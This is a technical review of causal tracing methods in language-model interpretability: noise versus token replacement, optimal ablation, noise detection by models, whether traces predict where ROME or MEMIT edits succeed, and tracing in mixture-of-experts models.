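Here noise finds all three Name Movers with every measure, while replacement with probability finds only one. Replacement probably missed the other two because probability exaggerates the largest effects, so head 9.9's effect may have raised the detection threshold above theirs. This doesn't explain why noise with probability still found them. Probability missed both Negative Name Movers under noise as well as replacement, which suggests that noise also left "Mary" with very little probability.

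Which token was corrupted mattered more than whether it was corrupted by noise or replacement. With logit difference, noise and replacement gave nearly the same heads when applied to the second "John" and exactly the same heads when applied to the earlier names. But only heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 were found both for the second "John" and for the earlier names.

Zhang and Nanda attribute this to the information each experiment traces. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" traces which name is repeated or where it first appeared. Changing the two earlier names keeps their positions and traces the names themselves. In the second case, restoring an S-Inhibition head can redirect the Name Movers, but the corrupted sentence has no intact "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a Name Mover's output supplies the name directly. The answer requires both the name and the signal that selects it, as in an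 AND circuit, so each experiment misses components whose effect depends on a part that is still corrupted. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens when a task has several important ones.

### Predicting a later year

The second task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years. In the full model, the total probability of later years exceeds that of the other years by 81.7 percentage points. When only the circuit receives the real start year, the difference is still 72.7 points.

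Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the last two digits of the start year or replaced them with "01", then restored one head at a time across 300 prompts. The heads in the known circuit are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1.

| Corruption and measure | Mapped heads found | Other heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Replacement, probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | None |
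| Replacement, KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.7 (harmful) |
| Noise, logit difference | 7.10, 9.1 | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4; 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 (harmful) |
| Noise, probability or KL divergence | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11; 5.9 and 7.6 (harmful) with at least one of the two measures |

Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as extremely noisy and out of line with the known circuit. That is fair for logit difference, where six of the eight heads found are outside the circuit. But with probability or KL divergence, noise finds five of the seven heads in the circuit, while replacement never finds more than four. Noise also produces more apparent false positives, which are heads outside the known circuit.

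Some of the extra heads may not be false positives. Hanna and colleagues built their map with the same "01" replacement, so the comparison favours replacement more directly here than in the task with names. For instance, a head that conveys only that the prompt contains a start year may behave the same for 1732 and 1701 but differently after noise. The map doesn't show whether the extra heads do something like this or merely reflect disruption.

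The definition of logit difference may add to the scatter. In this task it is the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years, and the two groups are rarely equal in size. After 1732, there are 67 later years and 32 earlier ones, so a head that raises the logit of every year by 0.1 raises the logit difference by 3.5, although it doesn't favour later years. For a start year near the end of the century, the same head would lower the logit difference. These errors largely cancel over many start years, but not completely over 300 prompts. Noise may make the problem worse if it disturbs heads that affect all years together.

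### Completing Python documentation

The third task is to complete a docstring, the description of a Python function written inside its code. The docstring lists the function's arguments line by line, and the model has to name the third, which it can copy from the function's definition. The model is a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, and it names the right argument in 56% of cases. Earlier work found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 move the name from the definition to the end of the prompt.

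Zhang and Nanda corrupted the third argument in the definition by adding noise to it or replacing it with a random word. They used 200 prompts and restored each head separately at each position. Most effects were at the corrupted argument or the last token.

| Measure | Corruption | At the last token | At the corrupted argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 3.0, 3.6; also 2.3, 3.5 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 |
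| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 3.6; also 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability | Replacement | 3.0, 3.6 | None |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 3.6 | None |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 3.0, 3.6; also 2.3 | None |
| KL divergence | Noise | 3.0, 3.6; also 2.2, 2.3, 3.5 | None |

With logit difference as the metric, noise also detected four harmful heads at the last token and two early heads at other positions. It made 14 detections in total, twice as many as replacement. With probability as the metric, the two corruptions gave the same results.

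Heads 3.0 and 3.6 appear with both corruptions and all three measures, usually with the largest effects. Noise was therefore reliable for the strongest components in this task, and the results differed between corruptions for weaker ones. Using logit difference doesn't make noise reliable for weaker components in general. Of the three measures, it gave the closest match to replacement when the second "John" was corrupted in the task with names, but it also gave the most unmapped heads in the task with years and the longest list of heads in this task.

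## Removing the subject with a learned constant

Noise and token replacement both put something in the subject's place that later layers can respond to. In the task with names, noise seemed to disrupt attention as well as remove information, and a replacement subject has its own answer. Li and Janson try to avoid both problems by replacing the subject with a fixed vector trained to do as little damage as possible.

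### Deletion and spoofing

Overwriting a component's value can worsen a prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information about the input that the original value carried. In spoofing, the new value misleads later computation. It may fit a different input, so the model processes the prompt as if it were that input. Or it may conflict with information from the rest of the prompt, making later activations incoherent because such combinations did not occur in training.

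By this definition, even an ordinary prompt can spoof. For example, the Colosseum can replace the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, and the model answers "Rome". A noisy embedding is more likely to cause the incoherent kind of spoofing. An off-distribution value can also be harmless if later layers process it as they would the original. Li and Janson find the idea of off-distribution inputs too coarse for internal components. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost every intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

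Spoofing is a flaw when the goal is to measure how much the model depends on a component, but replacement traces rely on it to produce their second answer.

An example adapted from Li and Janson separates the effects of deletion and spoofing. A classifier receives one of two equally common inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the right label a probability of 99%. If the component's value carried no information about the input, the classifier could do no better than give each label 50%, at a KL divergence of 0.64 from its clean output. If the researcher inserts the value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label 99%, and the divergence is 4.50. Drawing the value from a random input does this half the time and leaves the output unchanged otherwise, for an average divergence of 2.25. Deletion accounts for 0.64 of that and spoofing for the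 other 1.61.

### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

As before, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is the output on input $X$ with component $\mathcal{A}$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the clean output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them, usually as a KL divergence. The constant is the same for every input in the task, so it carries no information about any particular one.

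If the later computation were linear in the component's value and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the component's average value. A transformer is far from linear, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no total ablation has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the component always has the value $a$. A total ablation draws a value $A$, possibly at random, without regard to $X$. Its expected loss is

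$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,A),\mathcal{M}(X))\,\big|\,A\big]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]\;\ge\;g(a^*)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The first step groups the cases by the value drawn. In the second, the draw is independent of the input, so the expected loss within the group that drew $a$ is the same as if the researcher had fixed the component at $a$ for all inputs. The last step holds because an average of values of $g$ can't be lower than the lowest value of $g$.

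Both the constant and the random draw remove all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference, $\Delta-\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, to spoofing. The difference is a lower bound on the spoofing, since a component may have no neutral value. If every possible value suggests some particular input, even the best constant causes a little spoofing.

### Why added noise escapes the proof

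The proof applies when a Gaussian vector replaces the embedding, provided the vector is drawn independently of the token. Any loss beyond that of the best constant is then due to spoofing.

This argument doesn't cover causal tracing, which adds the noise to the embedding. The value is then $A=x+\varepsilon$, and knowing $A$ makes some tokens more probable than others. The expected loss given $A=a$ is no longer $g(a)$, so the second step fails. The conclusion can fail too, because with very weak noise the model can still identify the token and its loss barely rises, while the best constant removes the token completely.

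Added noise can therefore do less damage than the constant because it deletes less information, or more damage because it spoofs more. The total loss doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

### Tracing facts with the constant

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a learned constant in place of the subject's embeddings. For comparison, they also added Gaussian noise to the embeddings at three standard deviations, measured separately for each entry of the embedding. They used prompts from Meng and colleagues and similar ones from a later collection, keeping only those for which the model's most probable continuation was correct. They trained the constant on 60% of these prompts and tested both methods on the other 40%.

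They measured the indirect effect as the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers:

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;P[o]-P_{*,\,\text{clean }\mathcal{A}}[o]\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[P[o]\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P_*[o]\big]}\right)$$

The numerator is the shortfall that remains after restoring component $\mathcal{A}$, and the denominator is the average total effect. Because of the inner maximum, raising the answer's probability above its clean value does not increase the score further. The paper prints "min" instead of "max" for the outer operation, which would rule out any positive score.

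The training objective for the constant is the numerator, which in effect measures how well the model could answer if it received information about the subject only through $\mathcal{A}$. In the notation, each restored component has its own constant.

On the test prompts, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Li and Janson then restored the outputs of one, five or nine consecutive layers. The table gives results for five-layer windows.

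| Restored outputs | Noise | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, highest window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token, average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

With the constant, the highest attention window covers layers 30 to 34, in the same region as the late attention peak of the original trace. The constant raises the peak and lowers the scores of the middle layers. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 also each score above 8% on their own at the last token with the constant, whereas single layers have very small effects with noise.

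For windows of nine attention layers at the subject's tokens, noise gives slightly positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30, but the constant gives clearly positive effects only in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. The early effect fits the idea that attention assembles the subject's name.

With noise, restoring the MLPs at the last subject token, where the early site is, achieves 57% of the effect of restoring them at every subject token, but only 32% with the constant. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the earlier tokens of the subject matter more than Meng and colleagues had thought. The difference between the two percentages must come from subjects with several tokens, because the two restorations are identical when the subject has only one.

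Li and Janson draw error bars of two standard errors on their plots but don't state numerical intervals for these results. The score is a ratio of two averages from the same prompts, so they calculate its standard error with the delta method, which combines the variances of the numerator and denominator with their covariance. The standard error accounts for the choice of test prompts, but not for how much the constant would change if they retrained it. With either method, the highest score among many windows tends to be an overestimate.

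### What the shortfalls imply about noise

The two columns of percentages have different denominators. The total effect is 18.3 percentage points with noise and 21.9 with the constant. Multiplying each by the share not recovered gives the shortfall that remains after restoration, assuming that the 8.7% applies to every component:

| Restored outputs | Shortfall with noise (points) | Shortfall with constant (points) |
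|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token, highest window | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| Attention at the last token, middle windows | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| MLPs at the last subject token only | 14.8 | 19.5 |

In the first row, the constant scores 42.6% and noise scores 20.2%, but the model ends up only 2 points closer to its clean answer with the constant. If it had ended up equally far from that answer with both, the constant would still have scored 33%, because its lower starting point makes the score's denominator larger. The lower starting point therefore accounts for over half of the gap between the two scores.

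The other three rows are more surprising, because noise leaves a smaller shortfall than the constant that was trained to minimize it. The proof shows that no total ablation can beat the best constant on this measure, so either the model uses information about the subject that survives the noise, or the training didn't find a constant close to the best one for the test prompts. The second explanation is possible, especially if one vector has to replace every token of a long name.

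The first explanation would fit the calculation that an embedding under 3σ noise still identifies its token almost perfectly. It would also explain part of the early site. Restoring the MLPs at "Needle" might help more after noise than after the constant, because the rest of the network can combine their outputs with what remains of "Space", and the constant leaves nothing of it. The test described earlier, which replaces the embeddings with independent random vectors, would help decide between the explanations because it removes the subject completely and needs no training.

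### What counts as a better trace

Li and Janson consider the constant better because it locates the relevant components more precisely, with a few having large effects and most having almost none. However, the constant is trained to maximize the numerator of the score that measures these effects, so training pushes every effect up and partly accounts for the higher peak. Testing on separate prompts guards against a constant that fits only the training prompts, but it doesn't remove this bias.

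The low values in the middle layers are harder to explain this way, because training pushed those up too. They are therefore better evidence that the middle attention layers can't deliver the answer at the last token by themselves. However, a sharper trace isn't necessarily more accurate. If recall depends on many layers that each contribute a little, an accurate trace should look diffuse.

Optimal ablation has some support from outside factual recall. In the task with names, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn. They compared the resulting losses, measured by KL divergence, with those from inserting values from a sentence with different names.

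| Ablation | Average loss | Rank correlation with inserting other names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average over the task | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Value from the sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 1 |

Of the methods compared, the optimal constant gives the ranking of components closest to the one from the real alternative. This test is more independent, because the constant is trained without reference to the alternative sentences. The average losses still differ by a factor of eight, although for the median component the constant's loss is 89% of the alternative's. A few components must therefore account for most of the difference. Inserting the wrong names at those components may spoof the model, as Li and Janson's distinction would suggest. The comparison didn't include added noise, so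 it doesn't show how noise ranks against the constant.

A learned constant might also produce good answers by itself, by activating parts of the model that play no role in the task. To check this, Li and Janson kept only a few hundred connections between components and replaced the values passed along all the others with learned constants. The loss in the task with names was 0.176 with well-chosen connections and 2.723 with random ones. This suggests that the constants can't create the ability from arbitrary parts of the network, although Li and Janson trained them only briefly in this test. They also concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use, if several routes lead to the same answer.

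### Models that can report the noise

Spoofing by noise requires the model to respond to the noise itself, not just to the missing information. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They gave eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) a prompt containing two copies of a sentence. They added Gaussian noise to the outputs of attention and the MLPs at every layer while the model processed one copy, then asked it which sentence had been perturbed and took the most probable next token as its answer.

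Most models performed at chance without noise, but with enough noise all of them reached around 80% accuracy or more, and most answered every question correctly. The standard error was below 1.6 percentage points throughout. The sentences came from Wikipedia and were 15 tokens long, but most models reached 90% even with three-token sentences.

To test whether noise simply makes a model choose the noisy sentence, Fornasiere and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences on different topics and asked, for example, which one was about animals. A model that always chose the noisy sentence would be right half the time. The table shows the range of noise levels at which a model could locate the noise and still answer the topic questions. The lower value is the last level tested before accuracy at locating the noise departed from chance. The upper value is the last level tested before accuracy on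 the topic questions fell below 95%.

| Model | Lower noise level | Upper noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

These are absolute standard deviations, not multiples of σ. Internal values differ in scale between models, so the table doesn't show that Mistral is more sensitive than Seed relative to that scale.

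The models can also detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. When Fornasiere and colleagues showed a single sentence and asked whether they had perturbed it, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time without noise. At the upper noise level, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time, though the rates were lower for Llama, Olmo and Gemma. Noise didn't make the models answer "yes" to questions in general. On questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

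When the noisy copy of a sentence came second, most models assigned it a higher probability than the same copy without noise. This is evidence that those models don't pick out the noisy copy just because it is less probable. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the models may track how far their internal values lie from the usual range, but haven't identified the mechanism.

This makes it more plausible that noise acts as a signal in causal tracing. A restored state might then raise the answer's probability partly by reducing that signal, though the study doesn't show that this happens. Within the ranges in the table, the models detected the noise and still answered simple questions about the noisy sentence, so detecting noise doesn't by itself disrupt their use of the content. Causal tracing needs noise strong enough to disrupt the answer, and at that strength the effects of detecting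 noise and of damaging the content are harder to tell apart.

Causal tracing adds noise once, to the input embeddings, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues added a fresh draw twice in every layer. Over 32 layers, the sum of these 64 independent draws has a standard deviation eight times that of a single draw, ignoring how the layers respond to it. In their test closest to causal tracing, they added noise only in the first third of the layers, and the models located it slightly better than when it was added in every layer. They did not test whether the models could locate noise in the embeddings alone, nor did they test GPT-2 XL, which is much smaller than any of their eight models.

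## Whether a trace shows where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues used their traces to decide which weights to change when editing a fact. They reasoned that if restoring an MLP's output brings a fact back, that MLP probably supplies the fact, so changing its weights should be a good way to edit the fact. The trace doesn't test this last step, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Meng and colleagues also took a successful edit as support for the idea that the middle MLPs store facts.

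### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single matrix $W$, the second of the two matrices in an MLP. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that $W$ receives at the subject's last token, and the value is the MLP's output there.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely without changing much how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step inserts the pair:

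$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the edited matrix returns the new value for this key. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$. $C$ summarises the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces, and including it limits how much the edit changes what $W$ already stores. The edit is called rank-one because the added matrix is the product of two vectors.

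MEMIT, the method from "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", writes many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. Meng and colleagues used their freezing test to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that produces the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one by one.

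### Edit success, fact by fact

Good editing results at the traced layers don't show that editing other layers would have worked less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing for individual facts. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. They defined the tracing effect for the middle layer as the largest indirect effect at any token, as a share of the total effect.

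They then used ROME to insert a false answer $o'$ at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured the rewrite score:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o']-P[o']}{1-P[o']}$$

A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model is now certain of the false answer.

If the inference from tracing to editing held, an edit would work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions across all facts and layers to see how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explains:

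| Predictors of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

The 94.7% may reflect little more than ROME's failure at the last layer tested. ROME scored above 96% at every other tested layer, so those layers barely differ. Judging by the regression errors that Hase and colleagues report, a score of 98% at eight layers and about zero at the ninth would produce about 94% of the total variance. The regression therefore leaves almost nothing for the tracing effect to explain.

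The paraphrase score, which measures the same change on reworded prompts, is a fairer test because it varies more. The layer explains 27.9% of its variance, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. This gain of 2.4 points doesn't necessarily mean that larger tracing effects predict better edits, because the regression fits a separate slope for each layer, and negative slopes also add to the explained variance. Hase and colleagues also averaged the rewrite and paraphrase scores with a third score for leaving similar subjects unchanged. By this average, facts with larger tracing effects had somewhat worse edits at most layers.

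The rewrite results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with ten-layer windows, and with tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. Hase and colleagues also considered whether a fact might be spread so widely that any edit changes part of it. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but the tracing effect still added only 0.2 points for ROME.

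### Editing with a noisy subject

A trace recovers the true answer from a corrupted prompt, whereas a standard edit makes the model give a false answer to an intact one. Hase and colleagues built four variants of editing that reduce these differences. They tested each with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers that limits how far any weight can move. Their example uses a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

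| Variant | Subject | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from the tracing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
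| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 |

The last column shows how much more of the variance in the rewrite score the regression explains when it includes the tracing effect as well as the layer. It gives this figure for the editing method with the largest increase.

Fact Forcing has the same input and goal as the trace. When five layers were fine-tuned, adding the trace results to the choice of layer raised the explained variance in edit success from 63.4% to 66.6%. This gain is statistically significant, but it covers only about 9% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. The gain was 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer, 0.9 for MEMIT and only 0.3 for ROME.

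Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input. Fact Amplification supports this, since it has the same goal but leaves the subject intact, and it gains at most 1.1 points. With a noisy subject, both the restored values and the edited weights have to compensate for the noise, so it makes sense that they would succeed at similar layers. An ordinary edit has no noise to compensate for. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one.

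### Why tracing may fail to predict editing

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems. A trace shows which hidden states carry information about the fact, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. Since the weights are the same for every prompt, rewording a question can change which hidden states carry the information but not where the model stores the fact.

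*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such edits, gives examples in which rewording a prompt moves the peak of the trace. For the Eiffel Tower and "Paris", the trace peaks at layer 16 with "is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the peak moves from layer 18 to layer 14. These peaks can't all mark a single storage layer, though a few examples don't show how often such shifts happen or how much of them is random variation.

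*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that extract the answer afterwards. It argues that tracing by the effect on the output favours the extraction components, which makes edits to remove facts less robust. In its measurements, edits guided by causal tracing change a larger proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, but so do edits made without localization, so this difference isn't specific to tracing.

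Another explanation is that an edit can override a fact wherever the model stores it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because a transformer's layers can't be freely rearranged. Meng and colleagues, in contrast, conjectured that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. Both papers cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) for these opposite conclusions.

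*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a mechanism by which overriding could work. Using the names task in GPT-2 small, the experimenters looked for one direction in the layer-8 MLP's activations that would switch the position of the repeated name. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. The direction activates a pathway that normally has little influence. When random matrices replaced the MLP's weights, there was a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP had learned. The paper suggests that the same mechanism could explain Hase and colleagues' result, since a rank-one edit could activate such a pathway whether or not the fact is stored there.

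*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for edits to a model's internal representations. Wang and Veitch adapted training methods to find the best edit at a given location, and found that such edits at random locations can work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a trace found the right location.

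Noise may also have made the traces themselves misleading, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests. Hase and colleagues used unusually strong noise. Its standard deviation was 0.094, nearly four times the 0.025 that Meng and colleagues give for GPT-J. If 0.025 is 3σ, 0.094 is about 11σ. The gain in Fact Forcing would be consistent with a trace that partly measures how well a layer can compensate for noise.

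Instead of adding noise to the subject, Hase and colleagues also tried setting the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in a clean run and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. The drop didn't predict edit success either, which is evidence against blaming noise alone. But zeros can be off-distribution too, and zeroing outputs in a clean run tests whether they are necessary, so this check doesn't show what a real alternative subject would have given.

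### What the experiment can separate

The result is strong evidence that edits can override facts, because ROME succeeds at almost every layer regardless of what the trace shows. That alone could remove the correlation between tracing effect and edit success. If a trace correctly located a fact at layer 17 but ROME worked equally well at layer 5, the tracing effect wouldn't predict edit success. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a trace marks where the model stores a fact, marks where information about it passes, or is partly an artefact of noise.

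If the regression were repeated with replaced subjects and the relation remained near zero, noise couldn't be the main reason for the failure. Sharma and colleagues carried out part of this test in Mamba. They traced facts by replacing each subject with another real one, then applied ROME at every layer to 2,000 CounterFact records. Edits scored well over a broad range of early to middle layers, as in transformers.

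The traces and edits did place the end of this range at roughly the same layer. Restoring hidden states at the last subject token had a strong effect up to layer 46 but almost none afterwards, and edits to two of the three matrices scored lower after about layer 43. However, these results are averages over many facts, so they don't show whether the trace for one fact predicts where to edit that fact, which Hase and colleagues tested.

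### Choosing layers by measurement

Averaged traces may still help to choose one layer for all edits. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the results of editing at the layer chosen this way with those of editing at every layer. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and measured how often edits produced the new answer. The table shows some of their results on CounterFact and WikiBio, another editing dataset.

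| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

On CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, choosing the best layer for each fact improves on a fixed layer by only 1.3 points, so even a perfect trace for each fact could add little. WikiBio leaves more room for improvement, but editing the layer chosen by tracing works much worse than editing the best fixed layer.

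The best fixed layer in the table has an advantage because it was chosen on the test facts. But when Datta and colleagues chose it on a separate 10% of the data, performance was almost the same. They also propose a method that takes less compute, which compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, its overall scores were on average 1.9% higher than tracing's. Tracing did beat random choice, so an averaged trace contains some information about where to edit.

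Researchers still use traces to choose which layers to edit. For each of six models, *Moir* (2026) selects the adjacent layers with the largest summed indirect effect. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most, but it also tests MEMIT on eight candidate ranges with the same 1,000 facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) also trace their models but choose the edit layers by measuring edits directly.

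## Later uses in language models

Researchers in 2026 still corrupt prompts with 3σ noise, including with kinds of models and prompts that Meng and colleagues did not study. The newer experiments differ in which values they restore, where in the prompt they restore them, and how they measure the recovery.

### Models with many MLPs per layer

A mixture-of-experts model has several MLPs, or experts, in each layer instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The output of this expert block is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router.

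*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* applies the method to two mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every layer routes each token to eight of them. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each and routes each token to two. The paper takes its prompts from CounterFact and adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, as usual, but uses one noise draw per fact instead of ten.

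The experimenters restored the output of one whole expert block at a time, only at the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, attention dominated at that position, while the MLPs had their main effect at the last subject token. The experiment therefore tests only the late site and can't show whether these models also have an early one.

The score is the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one. A fact qualified if the true object led by at least 1 in the clean run and the noise reduced this lead by at least 0.5. Collecting 256 such facts took 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. Selection and tracing used the same draw of noise, so the selected facts tend to be ones whose lead this draw reduced unusually far.

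Half of the facts were used to choose a layer and the other half to test it, which avoids overstating the chosen layer's effect. In Qwen3, layer 44 ranked first in both halves. On the test facts, restoring its block raised the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the next-best layer. In Mixtral, layer 19 ranked first in the first half, but layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts (0.50 against 0.46). The paper therefore treats layer 19 as part of a broader band of useful layers.

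These repairs are small relative to the damage. Noise lowered Qwen3's logit difference by 5.7 on average, and restoring its best block recovered about 16% of that loss. The block computed its clean output from a clean input, so it may only have strengthened an answer that earlier layers had supplied.

### One expert or a pair

Restoring a block doesn't show which of its experts matters. The experimenters therefore defined an expert's contribution $c_e$ as the amount by which the block's output changes when they remove that expert and keep the router's other choices and weights fixed. They then added

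$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{corrupted})$$

to the block's output in the corrupted run.

In Qwen3, expert 69 of layer 44 was chosen from the experts that were active for at least half of the first 128 facts. On the test facts, repairing this expert raised the logit difference by 0.46, about half the effect of repairing the whole block and 0.40 more than repairing other active experts in that layer. Most of the gain came from a higher logit for the true answer (+0.39) rather than a lower one for the false answer (−0.07), so the choice of false answer is less of a concern. However, the repair never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

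One control tested whether clean values help by making a noisy run more normal. When the experimenters took $\delta_e$ from a different fact, the logit difference fell by 0.03 instead of rising by 0.46. A general correction for noise should have helped whichever fact it came from. The control doesn't rule out every general effect, because the logit difference stays the same when both answers' logits rise equally.

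In Mixtral, by contrast, the chosen expert raised the logit difference by only 0.10, less than other active experts did. Restoring the contributions of both experts from the clean run raised it by 0.46, as much as restoring the whole block. This pair beat randomly drawn pairs by 0.30, partly because random pairs can include experts that the router picked in neither run, which have no contribution to restore. Among experts active in at least one of the two runs, the clean pair still beat the average alternative by 0.18.

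That comparison was possible for the 70 of 128 test facts where the noise changed at least one of the two experts Mixtral selected. In a mixture-of-experts model, noise can therefore change which parts of the network run, as well as what input they receive. Substituting another real subject could also change the routing, but in a way that occurs with ordinary text.

### How the effect changes with the noise level

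The experimenters also varied the noise while keeping Qwen3's expert 69 fixed. The last column divides the gain by the fall.

| Noise level | Fall in logit difference | Gain from restoring the expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2σ | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
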